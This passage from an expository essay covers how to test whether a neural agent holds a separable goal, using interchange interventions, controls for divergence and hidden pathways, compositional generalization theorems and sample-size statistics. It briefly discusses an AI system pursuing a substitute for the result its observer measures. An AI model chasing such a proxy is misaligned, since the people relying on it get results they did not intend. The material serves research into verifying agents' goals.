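Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0 for some vector v, then adding v to h changes nothing downstream, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if a unit affects behaviour only through its sign, changing its value from 2 to 5 has no effect on behaviour, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other activations.

Other divergence is what Grant and colleagues call pernicious: it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In one of their examples, a layer receives four numbers, h1 to h4, and computes

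u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers A if u1, u2 or u3 is positive and B otherwise. Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u1 or u2. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This sets u1 and u2 to 0 and u3 to 0.5. The network then answers A, as the tester intended, but only because of u3, which no natural input activates.

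The same intervention can fail in another context. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a number c that depends on the context. The scores become

A: u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3, B: 0.25, C: u3 + c − 1

with ties going to the earlier letter. After the intervention, A scores 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5, so the network switches to C when c exceeds 0.75. In ordinary runs u3 is 0, and C cannot win unless c exceeds 1.25. If c is 1, then, the network classifies every natural input correctly but gives the wrong answer after the intervention.

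A defender of the split has this kind of case in mind. If c varies from maze to maze, an intervention could succeed in every familiar maze and fail in a new one that the agent handles well. A goal recorded in a very different maze may also be harder to transplant than one from a similar maze. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with the states of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations, and they are negligible where the network behaves almost linearly between the two.

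But divergence doesn't always excuse a failed swap. The intervention in the example added an average that matched no actual class A activation. A goal swap, by contrast, is supposed to produce the same state that the network would reach on the hybrid combination itself. If the state differs and later layers respond to the difference, then either the alignment map is wrong or the copied activations contain information about more than the goal. Either would be a problem for the claim under test.

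### Four controls

Suppose the maze walker is in a new maze, with the coin to the left and the key to the right. The tester gives it the instruction "coin", copies in the goal "key" from a familiar maze, and sees it go left. Four controls help to explain the failure.

The first is an ordinary run on the hybrid combination, with the instruction "key" in the new maze and no swap. If the agent goes left here too, it would have failed without the swap.

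For the second, the tester copies in the same goal from another environment, for example "coin" from a familiar maze into a "coin" run in the new one. If the diagram is right, this should change nothing. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used a similar baseline in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how language models report their confidence in an answer. They copied the activation at the line break after the answer from one trial of Gemma 3 27B into another. Some swaps paired a high-confidence trial with a low-confidence one, and others paired two trials with similar confidence. The second kind measured any disturbance caused simply by inserting a foreign activation. Swaps between different confidence levels moved the reported confidence towards the source's level, beyond this baseline. The researchers also matched the trials for length and repeated the swaps one token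 later, where they had no such effect.

A failed same-goal swap could mean that the transplant disrupted the network, or that the goal site also encodes something about the source maze. The agent's path may help distinguish the two. For example, an agent that stores its goal as a position walks competently to the wrong object, while a disrupted agent is more likely to wander or get stuck.

The third control is a swap between two runs in the new environment, such as "key" into "coin" in the same maze. It tests whether the goal site still controls the agent there, without introducing anything from another maze. The second and third controls are most useful together.

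| Same goal, from a familiar maze | Different goal, within the new maze | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | In the new maze, later layers take the goal from somewhere else |
| fails | passes | The copied activations carry information about their own maze, or clash with the new one |
| fails | fails | The map picks out the wrong directions here, or swapping at this site is disruptive in itself |
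| passes | passes | The familiar goal code has too little influence here to override remaining traces of the old goal |

The first row needs care, because a same-goal swap also passes if the site does nothing at all.

Finally, the tester can measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones. Kumaran and colleagues compared altered activations with the originals for three other interventions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, stayed above 0.99. They conclude that the changes were within natural variation. However, their stronger steering, which added a "confidence" direction to the activations, gave values of 0.992 to 0.995, slightly below the natural range. Similar shifts at the next token had little effect on reported confidence, which is better evidence that unnatural activations did not cause the results.

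They give no such figures for the swaps, where a distance measured at the site would be of little use. A swap that replaces the whole activation inserts one that the network produced, so nothing at that site looks unusual. Only its combination with the network's other activations is new, so the tester has to look for the effects in later layers.

For a goal swap, the ordinary run on the hybrid combination is again the most useful reference. If the agent behaves correctly in that run, and the swapped activations at the site nearly match the run's own, then the failure must come from elsewhere in the network, perhaps from a second copy of the old goal. Redundant copies do occur. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, Kumaran and colleagues found that swapping the activation after the answer changed reported confidence more than a control did, but replacing it with an average did not. The model's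 written reasoning contained similar information, which probably made up for the loss.

Testers can also try to prevent divergence. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped activation towards natural activations with the intended values. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. They then fitted 30 maps on artificial data with two relevant features and tested them on classes left out of the fitting. Maps with more divergence during fitting had lower IIA on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation. The task was very simple, but the result suggests that divergence on familiar inputs can help predict failure on unfamiliar ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface that natural activations occupy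 instead of in a straight line. In a new environment, both methods would need natural activations from that environment, and these are a poor target if the agent already misbehaves there.

### Comparing the swap with ordinary behaviour

The first control sorts swaps by whether the agent behaves correctly on the hybrid combination without a swap, and then by whether the swap produces the move the diagram predicts.

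| Ordinary behaviour on the hybrid combination | Swap gives the predicted move | Swap gives another move |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Supports the split in this environment, unless the swap worked through an unused pathway | Clearest evidence against the claimed split, if the other controls rule out disruption |
| Wrong | The planner can use the copied goal, so the agent probably fails to set its own goal here | Undecided until the tester compares the two wrong moves |

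If the agent reaches the key both when told to and when the tester copies in the goal "key" from another run, the result is what a split predicts. This is stronger evidence if the source run called for a different move, since otherwise the tester might have copied "go right" instead of "key".

If the agent behaves correctly in the new maze but the swap fails, the failure isn't due to an inability to combine this goal with this maze. The agent that stores the coin's position produces this result whenever the tester swaps goals between its training maze and the new one. Before blaming the split, the tester must check that the alignment map works on held-out swaps in familiar mazes and that the transplant does not disrupt the agent. If both checks succeed, the tester can reject the claim that this site holds a goal that works in both mazes. The network might still have a split at another site,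 or a more complicated one in which the maze influences the goal.

A network can behave wrongly in a new maze even though the swap works as predicted. Suppose the walls are an unfamiliar colour, which makes the network write "coin" into its goal site whatever the instruction. When told "key", it walks to the coin, but it walks to the key if the tester copies in "key" from a familiar maze. The planner and world model evidently work in the new maze, so the fault lies between the instruction and the goal. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the picture to the goal, but the planner still takes its goal from a separate variable. A hidden pathway or an overly flexible map could produce the same pattern, so a tester should also swap goals between runs in the new maze. If the wall colour is setting the goal, those swaps will change nothing, because the goal in every run there is already "coin".

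If an agent makes an error in the new environment both when it is given the goal directly and when the goal is swapped in, the tester can conclude little about the split without comparing the two errors. In the maze with crossed corridors, the agent with an outdated table goes to the coin when told to fetch the key, and it does the same when the tester copies in the goal "key". The swap has transferred the goal correctly, and the agent has made its usual mistake. The network with six memorised answers also makes the same wrong move with and without the swap. Its goal units carry the goal, but it has no planner that can use them in a new pairing. If the two errors differ, the swap has not reproduced the state that the hybrid combination normally creates, and the other controls may show why.

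A second score would make this comparison systematic. IIA compares the swapped run with the move of a competent planner. The tester could instead compare it with the network's own move on the hybrid combination:

N(b; G ← s) = N(goal(s), maze(b))

The right-hand side is an ordinary run with the source's goal as the instruction and the base's maze as the picture. If the network has the split in the diagram, the two sides agree even when its planner or world model is bad. Low IIA with high agreement therefore suggests a competence problem, while low agreement points to a problem with the goal site, the map or the swap itself. A network that makes the same move in every run would also produce perfect agreement, so the tester needs cases in which changing the goal changes the ordinary move.

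If testers discard every combination the network gets wrong, they keep only the top row of the table. This removes failures that would have happened even without the swap, but it also removes cases in which the network sets the wrong goal and a copied goal would have worked.

### Swaps that succeed by the wrong route

A successful swap can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

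h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 2·h2 + h3

Only h3 carries the signal, because the output doesn't depend on h1 and h2 never changes. Suppose the base is x = 1, the source is x = 5, and the tester swaps along a direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally. The swap uses the variation in h1 to activate h2, changing the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the tester had copied h3.

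Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to name the recipient. A direction that DAS found in one layer's internal units removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the rest of the network reduced this to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, the same check reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They called the first kind of result an interpretability illusion and recommended searching for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream.

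Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disputed the label and argued that the check would reject good explanations too. In the three-unit network, they removed the unread part of h3, the intended direction, and the output after the swap fell from 5 to 1.8. If we rescale the remaining direction to length 1, the output returns to 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. With or without rescaling, the check can't pick out the right direction in a network this small.

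Their objections to the experiments are more persuasive. The disputed direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only about 4% of swaps, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they had fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues replied that researchers should fit on many examples and test on different ones. (The GPT-2 directions had passed through a test of this kind, with new names, places and sentence templates.)

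A goal test scored by IIA would have rejected a direction that works 4% of the time. But the parasite features described earlier have much stronger effects, and newer experiments show that DAS can select an unused route over the one the model normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the study, so they did not change the models' ordinary behaviour. Switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when DAS was fitted with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes worked mainly through those pathways.

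In the pronoun task, two common measures of distance at the site did worse than chance at detecting these false successes. Activations that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded properly. Measuring distance can help explain why a swap failed, but a short distance does not show that a successful swap is genuine.

Liu and Chen's own test covers units further downstream. It reruns the altered network while keeping each one within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. A version that accounted for combinations did better in some models, but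 no version worked consistently.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range. This is some evidence against conspicuous hidden pathways, but the same measurement caught at most 2.6% of false successes in models with less visible planted pathways. In one exception, about 30% of DAS's successes in a verb-agreement task looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the main directions that carry the signal in Qwen2.5-7B.

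None of these experiments used unfamiliar inputs, which make the test harder to interpret. A unit that is inactive in familiar mazes may have a legitimate role in a new one. Holding it at zero would then make a genuine success look false, so the tester should take each unit's normal range from ordinary runs in the new maze.

### Which problems remain on familiar combinations?

Divergence, hidden pathways, redundant copies and badly fitted maps can also affect grade 1 swaps, and most of the evidence for these problems comes from such swaps between familiar inputs. Anyone who dismisses every failed off-distribution swap because the network might have been in an unnatural state would also have to doubt successful grade 1 swaps for the same reason.

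Grade 1 tests have two advantages. The agent has practised every combination, so it usually behaves correctly without a swap, and its training runs supply natural activations for comparison. In grade 2 and grade 3 tests, the tester has to obtain both from new runs without a swap, in which the agent may behave incorrectly. But *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching a single site generally cannot show whether a component's effect will stay the same when another part of the network changes. It recommends carrying out the interventions that such experiments leave out. For a goal site, that means swapping goals in the changed environment, because success in familiar mazes cannot show what will happen there.

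## Which unseen combinations should a test use?

An unseen combination could pair a known goal with a known maze for the first time, or it could involve a world with different physics. The tester has to choose which kinds to include, and a pass is evidence only about the kinds chosen.

### No agent works everywhere

The strictest possible test would require goal swaps to succeed in every environment, and no agent can pass it. Suppose two mazes look identical from the fork, but the coin is at the end of the left corridor in one and the right corridor in the other. A deterministic agent given the same picture and instruction makes the same move in both mazes, so it goes wrong in one. An agent that picks at random goes wrong half the time on average. Better pictures would not solve the problem, because someone can always build a maze too large for the agent's picture or memory.

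A standard that every network fails can't distinguish networks that have a split from those that don't. A usable criterion therefore specifies a domain, meaning a set of goals and environments and how often the test draws each combination. For example, a tester can check the claim that a network has a split for 20 objects in mazes of up to 15 × 15 squares, and could refute it without using a bizarre maze.

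### Three kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example for the maze walker | Grade of swap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pairing | The key in a type of maze that training paired only with the coin | 2 |
| The environment, but not its elements | Familiar walls and doors in a new arrangement | 3 |
| The kind of environment or goal | Icy floors on which the walker slides, or the instruction "avoid the coin" | 3 |

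Grade 3 covers the last two rows, so a tester should report them separately. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) makes a related distinction between a change of task, such as a new goal or reward, and a mismatch in physics or appearance. It also warns that success with rigid objects does not show that a robot can handle soft ones.

The separation matters because a single average can hide large differences. *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (2020) compares an agent built from one module per type of subgoal with one that uses a single network. In unfamiliar environments, the modular agent completed 57% of subgoals on average, and the single-network agent completed 46%. When the environment and the type of task were both new, neither agent completed subgoals successfully.

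New pairings are not always the easiest of the three. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes a network that takes a few solved puzzles as input and generates the weights of a second network to solve more of the same type. Each puzzle transforms a row of coloured cells, for example by mirroring it. The system produced almost no exactly correct answers on combinations of two transformations it had seen only separately, but it produced more on transformations it had never seen. A tester therefore can't skip grade 2 because the agent has passed something that looks harder.

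### When seen pairings determine unseen ones

Training may or may not settle what an agent should do with an unseen pairing. In the simplest case, each combination has a score that is the sum of one number for the goal and one for the environment:

s(g, e) = u(g) + v(e)

The score could be how strongly the agent prefers turning right to turning left. We can see which scores the training data determine by drawing a point for each goal and each environment, and a line for each pairing that occurred in training. In the earlier three-by-three example, training left out the coin in maze 1, the key in maze 2 and the gem in maze 3. The six remaining lines form a ring from coin to maze 2, gem, maze 1, key, maze 3 and back to coin.

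To find the missing score for the coin in maze 1, follow the ring from one to the other, adding and subtracting in turn:

s(coin, 1) = s(coin, 2) − s(gem, 2) + s(gem, 1)

The numbers for the gem and maze 2 cancel, which leaves u(coin) + v(1). If the three seen scores are 4, 7 and 4, the missing one is 4 − 7 + 4 = 1. If going round the ring the other way, through maze 3 and the key, gives a different answer, the score is not a sum of one number for the goal and one for the maze.

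The seen scores determine the whole grid if and only if the graph is connected. If it is, a path joins every goal to every environment, and the same calculation works along any path. If the graph is in two separate pieces, we can add 1 to the number for each goal in one piece and subtract 1 from the number for each environment in that piece. This leaves every seen score the same but changes every score that pairs a goal in one piece with an environment in the other.

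Statisticians have long known this condition. Wynn (2008), in *Algebraic solutions to the connectivity problem for m-way layouts*, describes it as being able to walk from any row to any other by stepping on columns. Economists use it when they split wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) notes that each connected piece needs its own arbitrary zero point, so economists cannot tell from wage data alone whether a worker in one piece contributes more than a worker in another.

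*Policy Stitching* (2023) starts from a disconnected grid, in which no training run links the two robot-task pairs. It trains one robot on one task and a second robot on another, then joins the second robot's module to the first task's module. To link the pairs, it chooses a common set of reference states from both tasks before training the modules.

### Why planning is not a sum

Planning rarely fits this additive form, because the best move for a goal depends on the environment. For example, in maze A the coin is on the left and the key is on the right, and in maze B their positions are swapped. Let D be the agent's preference for right over left, so it turns right when D is positive. Suppose training covers three of the four combinations of goal and maze.

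| | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| coin | −1 | +1 |
| key | +1 | not in training |

The graph is connected, so an additive rule gives a definite answer for the key in maze B, 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3. The agent turns right, with more confidence than in any other case, and finds the coin instead of the key. No other choice of numbers would fix this, because replacing "coin" with "key" has to raise D in maze A and lower it in maze B, but an additive rule changes D by the same amount in every maze.

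If D is instead the product of a number for the goal and a number for the maze, the same three scores give (1 × 1) / (−1) = −1, and the agent correctly turns left. The training data are the same in both cases, so the predictions for the unseen combination differ because of the assumed form of the planner.

The dependence on the environment also shows up in trained agents. *Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (2020) reports that agents trained in one environment until they stopped improving could fail drastically in others with different physics. The tests included simulated four-legged robots in different winds.

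How many pairings does a tester need once goal and environment interact? Crippa (2025), in *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models*, studies this for workers and firms, using a model that adds one interaction term to the sum:

s = α(g) + ψ(e) + β · α(g) · ψ(e)

Crippa proves that four seen pairings are enough to find β if they join each of two members of one side to each of two members of the other and the scores vary suitably within them. The three-by-three grid without its diagonal contains no such block, because any two goals share only one maze. The scores below show what can go wrong. Cells with two numbers did not occur in training.

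| Goal | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 1 or 6 | 3 | 5 |
| key | 0 | 1 or 6 | 2 |
| gem | 2 | 5 | 8 or 3 |

The six seen scores fit β = 1, with values of 1, 0 and 2 for the goals and 0, 1 and 2 for the mazes. They fit equally well with β = −1/4, with values of 6, 0 and 2 for the goals and 0, 6 and 2 for the mazes. The two versions predict different scores for every unseen combination. Adding the coin in maze 1 to the training data would complete a block of four and show which version is right.

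Crippa describes a general trade-off in which weaker assumptions about how the two sides interact require richer patterns of observed pairs. The network with six memorised answers is the extreme case. If each cell of the table can take any value, no set of seen cells gives any information about the others. The researcher can count the observed pairs but has to assume the form of the interaction.

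### Theorems on new combinations

The same two ingredients, coverage of the parts and a restriction on how they combine, appear in theorems about neural networks. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider outputs of the form

f(z) = C( φ₁(z₁), …, φₖ(zₖ) )

Each φ processes one part of the input and C combines the results. They prove that a model that fits the training data perfectly is also right on every new combination if four main conditions hold:

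1. The model uses the same C as the process that generated the data.
2. Every value of every part that appears in the test also appears somewhere in training.
3. The training combinations reveal each part fully.
4. The model's φs match the true ones on at least one training input.

The functions must also be smooth. The third condition requires more than showing everything once. In the paper's experiments, a network draws two coloured shapes, one of which can cover the other. If the front shape always hides the same piece of the back one, the training images never show that piece. An agent that walks mazes might have a similar problem if a maze appeared only with the goal "coin", because the agent could learn the way to the coin without learning the rest of the maze.

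In the main experiment, the training images showed every variation of each shape, but only alongside one or two fixed versions of the other shape. The researchers compared an ordinary network with one that drew each shape separately and combined them by a fixed rule. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect images and 0 for a model that does only as well as always drawing the average image.

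| Network and training images | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Network with built-in combination rule | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Same, with some positions never shown | 0.954 | 0.895 |

If the test had used only familiar combinations, the ordinary network would have looked nearly as good as the other. With some positions missing, the overall score fell only slightly, but the errors were concentrated at those positions. When the two shapes were always so similar that parts of the back one never appeared, R² on all combinations dropped to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since another version of the network did not meet the third and still scored 0.979.

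The first condition is the difficult one for a test of goals, because C would be the planner, and the tester is partly trying to find out whether the network has the right kind of planner. The theorem shows which training combinations would be enough if it has one.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a network that must learn the parts itself. The network compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. If the reconstruction is a sum of one image per object, and some further conditions hold, the network separates the objects and can draw them in every combination of the states each one had in training. In one experiment, the training images showed two balls that moved up and down but were never both in the upper half. The additive network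 could draw both balls in the upper half, while a network without the additive restriction could not.

One of the further conditions is that the training combinations form a single connected region. If they form two separate regions, the network may use the first half of its code for the left ball in one region and for the right ball in the other. Both theorems are about continuous quantities, so neither literally applies to a short list of instructions such as "coin" and "key".

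Lachapelle and colleagues also point out that separate codes are not enough to handle new combinations. Two networks can separate the objects perfectly on the training images and still produce different images for combinations not seen in training, unless something restricts how they turn codes into images. The network with six memorised answers has the same defect.

A network's architecture can supply the restriction. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trains networks on functions that process two inputs separately, add the results and transform the sum. A network with a separate block for each input could handle a region of inputs with no training data. When the target was a bell-shaped function, each block learned a quadratic, which is the correct component up to shift and scale.

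### Filling in a table of values

Reinforcement learning researchers have used a more flexible form than a sum to fill in missing combinations. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, arrange an agent's values in a table with a row for each position and a column for each goal. They give each position a short list of numbers φ(s) and each goal another list ψ(g), and estimate the value of being at s with goal g as

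V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so the effect of a goal can differ from place to place. The length of the lists, called the rank, controls how complicated the interaction can be. Six seen cells can be enough to determine a three-by-three table of rank 1, which has five free numbers, but not one of rank 2, which has eight.

In a small world of four rooms, low ranks were enough for near-optimal behaviour, although higher ranks still made the values more accurate. With a rank of 7, behaviour deteriorated gradually as more of the table was hidden, up to about 80% in some trials, so the method could often infer good values for unseen combinations of position and goal.

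Schaul and colleagues tested different kinds of novelty separately. In one test they hid individual cells. In another they trained on half of the possible goals and tested on the other half. In a third they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth, which the agent could reach. It helped that goals were themselves positions and that the network described both with the same features. *Bilinear Value Networks* (2022) also aims to generalize to new goals. It uses a similar dot product, in which one factor captures how the environment responds to actions near the agent's current state.

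Each row of Schaul and colleagues' table is a position in one world whose walls never move. The results show that an agent can combine a familiar goal and a familiar position that it has never seen together. They are not evidence about how it would handle a familiar goal in a different maze, where the whole table may change.

### Rewards that survive a change in dynamics

Research on learning rewards offers a precedent for naming a domain. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers the reward that the expert is trying to obtain. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when someone can use the inferred reward in an environment with different dynamics, meaning different rules for where each action leads. They define a learned reward r′ as disentangled from the dynamics, relative to the true reward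 r and a set 𝒯 of possible dynamics, if

best policy for r′ under T = best policy for r under T, for every T in 𝒯

The definition includes the set, so a reward can be disentangled for one range of environments and not for a wider one.

Many rewards fit the same expert. Suppose one reward pays only for reaching the coin, while another adds a bonus for every step towards it and an equal charge for every step away. Both lead to the same route in the training maze. If the program stores the bonus as a payment for an action, the reward has the form

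r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where Φ measures how promising a place is, γ discounts the future and T(s, a) is the place that action a leads to from s. The old dynamics are now part of the reward. At the fork, the bonus goes to turning left, and it still does after the corridors cross and left no longer leads to the coin.

Fu and colleagues tested this with a point that had to move around a wall to reach a target. The way round was on the left in the training maze and on the right in the test maze. They kept the learned reward and used it to train a new policy in the test maze. When the reward could depend on actions, the new policy headed along the old path, which was now blocked. When their method learned a reward that depended only on position, the new policy consistently reached the target.

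In a harder test, the expert was a four-legged robot that ran forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the learned position-type reward crawled on the hind legs and scored 130.3. This was well above the −58.8 from reusing a policy that imitated the original expert, but far below the 315.5 from a policy trained on the true reward.

The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the training environment, a learned reward that depends only on the state is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state. They also prove the converse, and *f-IRL* (2020) restates both the definition and the converse. One condition closely resembles the connected graph. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links must join all states. This condition is necessary for separating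 a sum f(s) + g(s′), over a state and the next state, into its two parts up to a constant.

Fu and colleagues train a new policy for each environment, so only the reward has to carry over. This is why a reward can work under all dynamics even though no agent works in every environment. In a swap test, by contrast, the agent keeps its old planner and world model, so it can make the wrong move even when the goal is good.

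Restricting the form of the reward can resolve the ambiguity, but so can watching the expert in several environments. If the coin is always on the left, "reach the coin" and "turn left" explain every move equally well, and a single maze with the coin on the right separates them. Fu and colleagues mention work by Amin and colleagues (2017) that starts from several training tasks and looks for rewards that carry over to new ones. A test should therefore include environments where rival goals require different moves, since a hundred mazes with the coin on the left separate these two goals no better than one does.

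### What behaviour can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much an observer can learn about an agent's choices in a new environment by watching it in familiar ones. Their assumptions favour the observer: the agent picks whatever decision it expects to give the best result, it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training, and the observer sees both the decisions and the results. The observer still doesn't know how the agent thinks those results come about.

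In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the disease. In training, 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The researchers construct two internal models that make the same predictions for the training patients but different predictions for the new ones.

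| Expected rate of good results in new patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Second internal model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model chooses treatment 1, and a system with the second chooses treatment 0. No amount of data on the training patients can show which model the system has.

Among all training patients, 40% had a blood pressure of 1 and did well on treatment 1, compared with 20% on treatment 0, an advantage of 0.2. The other 60% never had a blood pressure of 1, so the training data don't constrain the system's estimate of how they would respond. The limits on its estimated advantage for treatment 1 are therefore 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If more than two thirds of the training patients had had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates among them, the whole range would have been positive and an observer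 could have ruled out treatment 0.

One further theorem shows that the range narrows if the agent also predicts correctly in several other environments where experimenters fixed some of the variables. Another shows that if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, without learning how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. This second theorem is a mathematical version of the problem with "all possible environments", because a guarantee requires a specific description of what may change.

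The observer may also be wrong about the goal. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that pursues a substitute for the result the observer measures. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the observer again can't rule anything out. If the substitute counts as achieved in at least 90% of cases where the real result is good, the estimated advantage of treatment 1 can be as low as −0.64.

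These limits apply to testers who only observe. A tester who swaps goals inside the network has more evidence, because a swap can show which internal variable affects the move. But this evidence still comes from the environments where the tester makes the swaps, and the limits suggest making some of them in the environments that matter.

### A protocol

A tester who controls the agent's training can combine these requirements. Suppose there are 20 goals and 20 types of maze, which gives 400 pairings.

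1. *Declare the domain.* List the goals and the types of environment, and say how often the test will draw each combination. State which kinds of novelty the claim covers.
2. *Withhold pairings before training.* The tester might withhold 80, four for each goal and four for each type of maze. Every goal still appears in 16 types of maze and every type with 16 goals. Check that the graph of the other 320 is connected and contains plenty of two-by-two blocks.
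3. *Fit the alignment map and freeze it.* Fit it on swaps whose hybrids belong to 240 of the trained pairings, then score it separately on the other 80 trained pairings and on the 80 withheld ones.
4. *Drop swaps that leave the goal unchanged.* Leave out swaps for which both goals call for the same move as well. Same-goal swaps remain useful as controls, but they don't belong in the score.
5. *Report IIA by grade.* Give the agent's accuracy without swaps next to each figure, and divide grade 3 into new arrangements and new kinds.

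The pattern of withheld pairings affects how hard the test is. The tester could withhold every combination of eight particular goals with ten particular types of maze, instead of scattering the 80 gaps. All the goals and mazes still appear in training, but those eight goals appear in only half of the maze types. If the eight goals are all small objects and the ten types are all dark mazes, the agent never has to find a small object in the dark during training. This resembles the missing images of two high balls and is probably closer to how gaps arise in practice, where whole classes of situation tend to be absent together.

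Dropping same-goal swaps matters most when there are few goals. With two equally common goals, half of random swaps leave the goal unchanged. If the test kept those swaps, a site with no influence on the agent would score at least 50%, as long as the agent behaves correctly without swaps.

### How many swaps are enough?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent swaps all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 swaps can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

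The calculation assumes that the swaps are independent. If the tester makes 300 swaps in only ten mazes, and the swaps within each maze tend to all succeed or all fail, the test effectively has ten observations. Success in all ten mazes is compatible with failure in up to 26% of mazes overall.

The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the swaps. If the sample contains only grade 1 swaps, 300 successes put no limit on failures in grade 2. Even in a mixed sample of 300, a type of combination that makes up 1% of draws will appear only about three times. A tester who wants the 1% limit for each grade needs about 300 swaps in each.

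Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds a general method around this point. It defines the score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, then calculates a confidence interval for that average. One experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that keeps half the capacity of one hidden layer. Asiaee swapped a random selection of the simplified layer's coordinates between images. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, since neither figure is the simplified network's "true" accuracy.

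The method also lets testers check results as they come in. Someone who checks after every 50 swaps and stops when the score looks good will overstate the result, because ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the tester looks. For the simplified network with 10% swaps, one version of these sequences needed 1,219 trials to certify agreement of at least 90%, while another, which uses the low variation in the results, needed 93.

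Testers can also search for failures without biasing the estimate. They sample more swaps where they suspect failures, then give those swaps less weight in the average to correct for the oversampling. In Asiaee's experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for certifying a high score. In one case, certification took 131 trials instead of 64.

Choosing the best of several candidate sites requires another correction, because one of them may do well by luck. The simplest method divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the candidates. With ten sites, the chosen site needs about 530 swaps without a failure, instead of 300, to support the same 1% limit. If the tester draws fresh swaps after choosing the site, 300 are enough. None of these corrections can detect a parasite feature, which may pass every swap in the sample. Asiaee treats estimating a score reliably and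 determining whether the proposed diagram captures the network's causal structure as separate problems, and the method addresses only the first.

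## Is holding up on unseen combinations part of having a separate goal?

Suppose an agent passes every goal swap on familiar combinations but fails many that create new ones, and controls rule out a faulty map and a disrupted network. We could conclude that the agent never had a separate goal, or that it has one that works over a limited range. The choice depends partly on how we define a separate goal, but it affects what a tester may infer from a pass. Philosophers were debating a similar question long before interchange interventions existed.

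### A rock that runs a program

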